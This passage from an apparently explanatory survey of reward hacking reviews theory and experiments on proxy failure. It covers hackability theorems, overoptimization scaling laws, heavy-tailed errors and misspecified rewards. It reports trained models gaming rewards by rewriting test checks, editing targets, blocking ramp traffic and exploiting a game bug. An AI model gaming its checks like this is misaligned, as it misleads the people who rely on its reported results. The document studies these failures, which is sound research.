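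The starting probability of a hack doesn't fully determine how reachable it is either. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and measured when hacking took over, meaning the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses were hacks. Hacking took over later in some models that had hacked more often before training than in others that had hacked less. For the same starting model, the timing changed with the order of the tasks, the number of responses per task and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. It also varied between runs with identical settings. Reachability therefore depends on both the model and its training procedure, and it is a matter of degree.

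### The coarseness of the proxy

Even if a model can take an action and the environment permits it, the action is a path to reward only if it raises the proxy score. If Khalifa and colleagues had used their comparison with the original puzzle as the training reward, the models could still have edited the same files, but the edits would not have increased their reward.

A coarse proxy gives the same score to many behaviours that differ in how well they serve the goal. In the earlier example, a program should return the nth prime. It can be right or wrong on each input from 1 to 10, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns of success on those inputs. Three tests check three of these inputs and leave seven unchecked, so 2^7 = 128 patterns pass. Only one of them is right on all ten inputs. Each test on another input halves the number that pass.

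Coarseness creates c3 paths, but as in the earlier coding example, training favours them over honest work only when honest attempts sometimes fail.

### Why one cheap path is enough

A single exploit can be enough to make the proxy fail. In the coding example, one exploit with a starting share of 1% eventually displaced the honest solutions, and the expected goal value peaked at a pressure of about 5.6. Replacing it with ten exploits of 0.1% each would change nothing, because their combined share is the same. If ten exploits of 1% each took the place of failed attempts, the expected goal value would start falling sooner, at a pressure of about 3.2.

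Khalifa and colleagues examined two of the models that hacked and found this pattern in both. Each had settled almost entirely on one method. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the stronger model's hacks, rewrote the check. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack by reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to match an expression it could compute. The environment allowed both models to use either method.

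The number of paths still matters because it affects the chance that at least one of them is usable. Suppose each of n possible paths has a probability q of being independent of the goal, better paid than honest work and reachable. If the paths are independent of one another, the chance that at least one qualifies is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each path independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance (q) of being an exploit, the probability that at least one exploit exists is about 1% for ten paths, 63% for a thousand and over 99.9% for ten thousand. Real paths are seldom independent, because a single permission, such as write access to the tests, can open many exploits at once. The number of tools or actions is therefore only a rough indicator of this probability. This goes a little beyond John and colleagues, who say only that complexity may raise the probability that easy actions that improve only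 the proxy exist.

Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019), in *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, modelled an AI that chooses among many strategies by their returns, without knowing which ones are unethical. They found that when unethical strategies are a small share of the options, the AI picks one considerably more often than that share would suggest. For example, if there are a million strategies with normally distributed returns, and the 1% that are unethical earn one standard deviation more on average, an optimizer that takes the highest return will pick an unethical strategy nearly half the time. This happens because a modestly higher average makes extreme returns much more likely.

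The size of the effect depends on how common extreme returns are. Beale and colleagues found that, under mild assumptions, an unethical choice is almost certain when returns have thin tails, as in a normal distribution, and becomes less likely when heavier tails make extreme returns more common. John and colleagues cite this work for the claim that heavier tails increase the risk of proxy failure, but in its results heavier tails lower the probability of an unethical choice.

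### When does a proxy rank behaviours wrongly?

If an engineer knows what a model could do, is any imperfect proxy safe? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal answer. Let J1(π) be the expected total of the true reward under policy π, and J2(π) the expected total of the proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

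J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′)

Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. But leaving something out of a reward doesn't always make it hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all.

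The second proxy stops being safe once the robot can behave randomly, even though neither reward has changed. A robot that cleans only the attic, on 90% of days, earns an average of 0.9 under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy gives the worse robot the higher score.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which means that around some policy one can adjust all the action probabilities slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value. If neither the proxy nor the goal is trivial, the proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the goal, meaning that both rank all the policies in the set identically.

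The proof relies on a linear formula for the value of a policy:

J(π) = sum over states s and actions a of R(s, a) × F_π(s, a)

Here R is the reward and F_π(s, a) is the visit count, the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. If the visit counts are coordinates in a space, value under each reward rises in a particular direction. When two rewards have different directions, some small step raises value under one and lowers it under the other, and an open set of policies has room for that step. Considering only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum doesn't prevent this, because they also contain an open set. Considering only nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent it either.

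Skalse and colleagues stated that any finite set of policies allows a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that Skalse and colleagues' proof also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. Some policies must tie before any preference reverses, and the reward at that point is the proxy. If all the visit counts lie on one line, every pair of policies ties at the same point, so the reward there is trivial. The correction is minor because few sets of policies have visit counts that all lie on one line.

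Both theorems depend on which policies a model can represent and which are available to it. Limiting the model to a short list of behaviours makes a safe, imperfect proxy possible in principle. But the theorem for finite sets of policies proves only that some such proxy exists, and an engineer's test suite may not be one.

The theorem about open sets doesn't apply directly to a language model. The model has far fewer parameters than possible situations and responses, so training cannot adjust every probability independently, and the model's policies contain no open set in the required sense. A similar argument still works for changes to the parameters rather than the probabilities. Wherever the gradients of the true reward and the proxy point in different directions, some small change in the parameters raises one and lowers the other. This extension is an inference from the proofs, not a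 result in either paper.

None of this shows that training will make the harmful change. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts harmless disagreements. It treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, even though training on dishes would never find that policy. They suggest that future work weigh each disagreement by how likely it is to arise during optimization, which would bring reachability into the definition.

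### Errors in the simulated world

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the result to errors in a world model, which predicts what follows from each action. An engineer may train a policy inside a world model instead of in the real environment, so the reward can be correct while the predicted consequences are wrong. The paper defines two world models as exploitable if one ranks a policy π above π′ and the other ranks π′ above π.

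Value is not a linear function of a world model's probabilities, so the result required a new proof. The proof compares the gradients of the two value functions at each policy. If they point in different directions, some small change to the policy improves one value and worsens the other. If they always point the same way, the two functions rank all policies identically. So on any set of policies containing an open set, two non-trivial value functions that are not equivalent must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The result applies to both wrong rewards and wrong world models.

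The guarantee for finite sets does not apply to world models. The paper constructs a task with two states and three policies in which all world models rank the policies the same way, so no world model can be safe and also rank them differently from the true model.

The paper also derives a limit within which large disagreements cannot occur. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the predicted probabilities for the next state, measured by total variation distance. Two models are ε-exploitable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite ways, each by a margin greater than ε. This cannot happen as long as the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count towards the total reward, is at most

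H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate, with δ = 0.0001, extends H to only 101 steps. If this carries over to the simulated settings where engineers train agents, longer tasks leave much more room for exploits, even when every step is nearly right. The theorem shows only that a serious disagreement can occur beyond the horizon, and a given learner may not find it.

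### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies where optimizing a proxy leads if it continues indefinitely. In the paper's model, the state of the world is a list of L features, all of which people value, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Limited resources restrict which states are feasible, and each feature k has a lowest possible value b_k. The proxy and the true utility strictly increase with each feature they include, and resource use strictly increases with every feature.

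Their first theorem is that if a process that maximizes the proxy converges to a state s*, then every feature k that the proxy omits ends at its minimum, s*_k = b_k. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources without affecting the proxy, and spending them on a feature in the proxy would raise the score, so the process could not yet have reached the maximum.

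One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four features can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each feature a value of 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of only revenue and engagement quality, and no feature can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 on each of those two and zero on the others, for a total of about 14.1.

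Their second theorem states when such losses can be arbitrarily large, using a condition that Neth calls Compactness in *Against Proxy Optimization*. For every level of true utility, the states that reach at least that level and satisfy the resource limit must form a compact set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must either use too many resources or push utility below the chosen level. Compactness holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, utility level u and omitted feature, there is a threshold such that optimization eventually reduces utility to u or lower whenever the feature's minimum is below that threshold.

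These theorems describe a harm that requires no faked result. An engineer who rewards speed but omits readability may get programs that really are fast but that nobody can maintain. In the causal diagram, work on the omitted feature belongs to c1, and optimization diverts resources away from it. The argument requires real scarcity, as when faster code has to be less readable, and a proxy that always rises when a measured feature improves. A verifier with a maximum score of 1 doesn't meet the second requirement, because a program that already passes gains nothing from sacrificing more readability. A learned reward model with no maximum score may come closer.

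Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the optimizer eventually reaches the proxy's maximum or comes as close to it as possible. Their result applies to any algorithm that does this, but it cannot be used to determine whether a particular training run will.

### Neth's two conditions

Neth argues that Compactness doesn't identify the cases in which proxy failure occurs. The argument uses two features, x and y, which could stand for happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither feature can fall below 0, and the resource limit is

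2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, which gives a true utility of about 6.64. Maximizing the proxy instead leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true utility of about 4.25.

Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. From (3, 3), true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25, but from (2, 2) it rises from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not imply that optimization lowers true utility. The theorem guarantees harm only if an omitted feature can fall low enough, and in Neth's example the minimum of 0 is too high. If y could fall to −5, x would still reach only about 4.32, and true utility would end at about −0.68.

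Neth also considers Compactness too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and proxy failure can occur under some of these functions. Suppose true utility is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Its lower limit violates Compactness, but it ranks all states exactly as x + y does, so maximizing the proxy still leads to the same inferior state.

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. When this condition holds, maximizing the proxy cannot produce the best feasible state, because it drives all omitted features to their minimums. In the example, the best state has y at 3.32, so Minimal Balance holds.

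Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with this feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximizing the proxy must then lead to a state worse than the starting one. In the example, no feasible state with y = 0 has a true utility above about 4.25, so the condition depends on whether the starting state's true utility was higher than that.

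| Start | True utility at the start | True utility at the proxy's maximum | Change | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | about 4.25 | about −1.75 | holds |
| (2, 2) | 4 | about 4.25 | about +0.25 | fails |

In machine learning, Actual Balance suggests that a model with more valuable unmeasured qualities has more to lose. A network with random parameters has little to lose, but a language model that already writes clear and honest answers before reinforcement learning could lose a good deal if the reward ignores clarity and honesty. Neth does not apply the condition to training in this way, and the scarcity assumption would again have to hold.

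The optimizer's path matters as well as its end point. Suppose it starts at (2, 2) and lowers y only when it has no other way to raise x. It can raise x to 4, bringing true utility to 6, before it has to lower y. Stopping there would achieve about three quarters of the possible gain in true utility, since the best feasible state has a true utility of about 6.64. Neth's conditions concern only the long run, and he notes that short-run results would need further assumptions about how the optimizer moves.

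*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also defines reward hacking relative to a starting point, a base policy such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. A proxy has to correlate with the true reward on the situations and actions that the base policy produces, but it may diverge without limit on those it rarely or never produces. A policy that optimizes the proxy counts as reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, an exploit can lie outside the model's usual behaviour, where an engineer checking the proxy would have had little chance to notice it. The definition doesn't specify how far training has to move the model to reach the exploit.

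## What happens to the goal as optimization pressure grows?

If regulatory feedback drives proxy failure, stronger feedback should pull the proxy further from the goal. Testing this requires measuring the goal at many levels of optimization pressure, which is expensive when the goal is human approval. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people.

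### The gold-model experiment

The researchers called the stand-in the gold model. It had 6 billion parameters, and they defined its score as the goal. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better, and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. These proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout, without using it in training.

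The researchers applied pressure in two ways, through reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged language model writes n responses, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. This also shifts the distribution of responses, and the new distribution's KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers measured pressure as d, the square root of the KL divergence.

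With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted its change from the starting point:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted for each proxy, so this β is not the pressure in the earlier formula for the exponential tilt. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means losses overtake them sooner. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

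With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives this curve:

| Responses n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β) and has a height of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both. Under reinforcement learning the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is more sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20.

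KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning took much more divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

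### What moves the peak

Larger proxies could withstand more pressure. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, while α stayed nearly constant under reinforcement learning. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies did little better than guessing. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not.

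Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

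*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the goal. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, although a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score reached with each. The peak gain grew as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 57.1% for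 a straight line in M. A formula with log M explained 99.0%, and the square root fit clearly better only for the larger proxies.

Either way, adding data brings improvement very slowly. Under the square-root formula, repeating the gain made by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

Their explanation treats optimization as picking the best of many random draws. If the gold scores of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N draws beats the average by at most about σ√(2 log N). A KL divergence of K allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of e^K responses, so the gain cannot exceed σ√(2K). This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gain is roughly proportional to d. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry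 no information about the rest. If p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) either. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

These limits explain why the gold score stops rising, but not why it falls. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of each response's gold score given the data. Its average over any policy's responses therefore equals the average gold score, so raising one raises the other. The decline must come from the ways real reward models differ from this best estimate.

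Gao and colleagues suspect the main cause is that a reward model learns from typical responses, while optimization leads to unusual ones. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) supports this view. It reports the same rise and fall for ordinary best-of-n sampling, but steady improvement once the selection rule subtracts a penalty for unfamiliar responses.

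The gold model has errors of its own. Gao and colleagues show the answers the proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10 it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n between 100 and 1,000 it picked a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. The smooth curves average over many prompts and don't measure any further divergence between the gold model and human judgement.

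### A geometric reason for the turn

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains how the goal can fall even when proxy and goal are simple and fixed. As in Skalse and colleagues' proof, each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts. The possible policies fill a flat-walled region of this space. As long as the policy is inside the region and the angle between proxy and goal is below 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also improves the goal. When the policy reaches a wall, it can only move along it, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the goal.

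A hypothetical robot has three hours to tidy a house. Cleaning a room properly takes two hours, and hiding its clutter takes one. The owner cares only about cleaned rooms, but the proxy counts a room with hidden clutter the same as a cleaned one. For simplicity, the robot can do fractions of a room.

The robot raises the proxy fastest per unit of change by increasing both activities at the same rate. Starting from idleness, it does this until it cleans one room and hides the clutter in another, which uses up the three hours. The proxy is now 2 and the goal is 1. The robot can then raise the proxy only by cleaning less, because each room it stops cleaning frees enough time to hide the clutter in two others. It ends up hiding the clutter in three rooms, with a proxy of 3 and a goal of 0.

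The paper also derives a rule for stopping in time. The engineer needs an upper bound θ on the angle between proxy and goal, and stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance in the space of visit counts falls below

sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

In the robot example, the angle is 45 degrees and the length is √2, so the threshold is 1. The first stretch gains about 1.41 per unit of distance and the second only about 0.45, so the rule stops the robot at the corner, where the goal is highest on this path. But an engineer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees would use a threshold of about 0.25 and let the robot continue to the end.

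The researchers tested these ideas in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees, using proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Drops were less likely when the angle was small. They became more likely with more pressure, because each new wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated their test cases, so it is weak evidence of how often real training fails. But the experiments do show that an imperfect proxy can often be fully optimized without the true reward falling.

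Early stopping prevented every drop, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most of the others would have kept rising. It also requires visit counts, which are hard to compute for large systems.

### Light and heavy tails

Another approach is to ignore the path and examine the outputs left after selecting only the highest scores. If the proxy equals the goal plus an error, a very high score can come from a very good output, a very large error or some of each. Which is most likely depends on the tails of the goal and error distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare in each. The probability of extreme values shrinks at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed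 one.

As a light-tailed example, suppose the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of any proxy score then comes from the goal and half from error, so an output that scores 10 has an expected goal value of 5. Picking the output with the highest proxy score gives an expected goal value of about 1.1 from 10 outputs, 2.3 from 1,000 and 3.4 from a million. The proxy overstates the goal by more as the number of outputs grows, but the expected goal value keeps rising.

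*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes a heavy-tailed case in which an output's score is the sum of a goal value, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an independent error that follows a power law. Suppose the error always exceeds 0.01, and exceeds any larger value x with probability (0.01/x)³. For any threshold m of at least 1.01, the average goal value among outputs that score above m is then m/(2m − 1).

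| Threshold m | Share of outputs selected | Average goal value |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | 1 in 200 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 in 2.7 million | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 in 850 million | 0.53 |

Moderate selection finds nearly perfect outputs, but extreme selection does hardly better than picking at random. No output can have a goal value above 1, so an output that scores 10 must have an error of at least 9, and an error that large is almost as likely for a bad output as for a good one.

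El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found cases where further optimization neither helps nor harms. With the same goal and an exponentially distributed error, the average goal value rises and then levels off. If the error depends on the goal, however, optimization can make the average goal value fall without limit. In their example, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every goal value, but its tail is heaviest for the worst outputs, so stronger selection favours worse and worse outputs.

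Beale and colleagues found that heavier tails had the opposite effect, but in their model the returns of all strategies were heavy-tailed, while here only the error is.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn a very high proxy reward while staying very close to its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose the starting policy has a one in a million chance of producing an output with a reward of 1,000. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds about 1 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.006. If rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 0.5. In the limit, the proxy reward can grow without bound while the divergence approaches zero and the policy serves the goal no better than before.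 A low KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that optimization pressure has done little harm.

Current reward models may not have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two of them, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found reward distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But they could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and errors in future rewards may have different tails.

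Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the expected goal value without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw that value fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors in reward models are not independent of quality, though they do not rule out heavy-tailed errors in the models Gao and colleagues used.

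Even when the error is light-tailed, optimizing the proxy can fail if the error depends on the goal value. In one example, goal values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Outputs with a goal value between −1 and 1 get a normally distributed error with standard deviation 2, and all other outputs get no error. The error averages zero at every goal value, so the proxy is unbiased. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs, because only they can have a large error, and the expected goal value returns to zero under heavy selection.

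Dependence between the goal and the error is not enough, however, to make the goal rise and then fall. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies goals and errors that are jointly normal but correlated. If the goal varies more than the error, selecting on the proxy still raises the goal without limit, whatever the correlation. More generally, when the variables are jointly normal, the expected goal value is a linear function of the proxy score, so it cannot change direction. The paper also gives a case with dependent, heavy-tailed errors in which the goal falls faster when the tail is somewhat lighter. The tails matter a great deal, but predicting the outcome also requires knowing how the errors relate to the goal.

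### Errors that help and errors that stall learning

The tail results describe the limit of very strong selection. Before that limit, the effect of a proxy error on policy gradient training depends on how often the policy produces the affected outputs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses this to classify errors as harmful, benign or beneficial. Its theory covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients.

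Two kinds of proxy error are usually harmless. If an output deserves a low reward and the proxy gives it a different low reward, training still makes the output rarer, as long as the proxy's reward is below the policy's initial average reward. Errors on outputs that the initial policy almost never produces also have little effect, because rare outputs barely influence the update. This second guarantee holds for a fixed length of training and weakens rapidly as training continues, so a rare exploit may still become common later.

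An error in the proxy can even help. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 30% and 69% for these three groups, so that the average reward is −0.44. In the simplest version of their model, logits rise as in the earlier coding example, at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144 for the best output and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre one, about 26 times as fast. The policy can therefore stay concentrated on the mediocre output for a very long time, even though the reward is correct. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the policy moves directly to the best one.

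The same mechanism makes some errors harmful without any reward hacking. Suppose a proxy gives a bad output a middling reward but still ranks the best output first. Fully maximizing this proxy would produce the best output, but training may get stuck on the bad one, which the model produces more often early in training. More training then improves the proxy and the goal very little.

Shang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts that each set two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only if both were. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, the model could learn only that one under partial credit, but it learned both under the stricter reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, the model tended to learn both under either reward.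 Exceptions included cases where partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed.

Counting a proxy's mistakes seems to be a weak way to predict its effects. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models and compared the improvement in a simulated true reward with each reward model's accuracy at ranking responses. A measure that ignored errors unlikely to do harm usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version reached a correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

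### Does pressure alone predict failure?

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gap between proxy and gold scores widened as pressure increased, which in one sense supports the prediction from the first condition. But the goal can still improve while the gap widens, as it does in the normally distributed example, where the gap grows from 1 at a proxy score of 2 to 5 at a proxy score of 10. For the goal to fall, training must also find outputs that score higher on the proxy than the ones they replace but serve the goal less well. The second condition concerns whether such outputs exist and whether training can reach them.

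Optimization pressure alone is therefore not enough to predict whether or when the goal will start to fall. The stopping rules need further information about the goal. The rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* requires a bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the expected true reward has at most one peak under best-of-n and two related methods, which makes the best stopping point easier to find. Its procedure still needs samples of the true reward for calibration. The single peak may not be universal. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations for log-normal error, which is heavy-tailed, the goal rises, falls and rises again as selection becomes stricter, though they caution that the calculations may be unreliable.

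## Do larger and more capable models hack more?

A larger neural network can represent more behaviours, so it should have more ways to get reward, including ways that bypass the goal. John and colleagues' second condition therefore suggests that more expressive policies hack more. A 2022 experiment with small networks partly supported this prediction. Later comparisons of language models gave mixed results, largely because "capability" covers several things that affect hacking differently.

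### Small networks trained on flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for tasks in four simulated environments. The tasks were steering self-driving cars among human drivers, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and flying the plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers trained policies on each proxy and then measured the true reward.

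They sorted the flaws into three types. A misweighted proxy includes everything the designer cares about, but in the wrong proportions. An ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. An error of scope restricts the measurement to part of the system, such as the road near a junction.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? |
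|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes |
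| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes |

Only one of the four misweighted proxies led to a fall, compared with three of the four ontological errors. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a misweighted proxy at least gives some reward for everything the designer wants.

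The main experiment varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward, and for the five proxies marked "yes" they earned less true reward. In four of these cases the drop was sudden, because networks above a certain size switched to a different strategy.

One of the sudden drops occurred where cars join a highway from a ramp. Small networks let their cars merge, which briefly slowed the traffic. Large networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which can raise the average speed the networks were rewarded for. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and a tenth is on the ramp. If it merges, all ten average 20 metres per second. If it stops, its driver never arrives, but the other nine cars average 25 metres per second and each save ten seconds per kilometre. The average over all ten, counting the stopped car as zero,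 rises to 22.5.

Pan and colleagues also checked three other kinds of capability:

- Finer actions: they rounded the accelerations of the traffic policy to multiples of a fixed step. As the step became smaller, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
- Better observations: more random testing gave the COVID policy more accurate information about infections. The proxy reward was similar, but the true reward was slightly lower.
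- Longer training: in Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, both rewards rose at first and then the true reward fell. The table marks this proxy "no", so longer training apparently did harm that larger networks had not.

Four of the nine proxies didn't follow the predicted pattern as networks grew. One of these, in the game Riverraid, rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so greater skill increased both rewards. Some policies still found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let it survive without flying.

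Whether a fall in true reward counts as a failure also depends on how the true reward is chosen. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the researchers based the true reward on the patient's total cost. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks used so much insulin that the total cost went up. A patient who could afford the extra insulin might still prefer their treatment for its lower risk.

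The experiment is fairly close to a direct test of policy expressivity, since each comparison kept the task and the proxy fixed. But the networks were small, trained from scratch, and knew nothing about people. The traffic policy received only positions and speeds, so it could not infer that the passengers on the ramp wanted to get home. Language models can often make such inferences, and in their one comparison of policy sizes, Gao and colleagues found almost no difference in when the gold score peaked.

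### Coding agents with visible and hidden tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They tested coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, on 30 large programming tasks. The tasks ranged in size from a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, with a reference solution of about 110,000 lines.

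Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see and run the first set, which checks features one at a time. The researchers keep the second set hidden, and its tests combine the same features as a real user would. In the database task, for example, visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test may require both in one query. The specification states that users will combine features, and each reference solution passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

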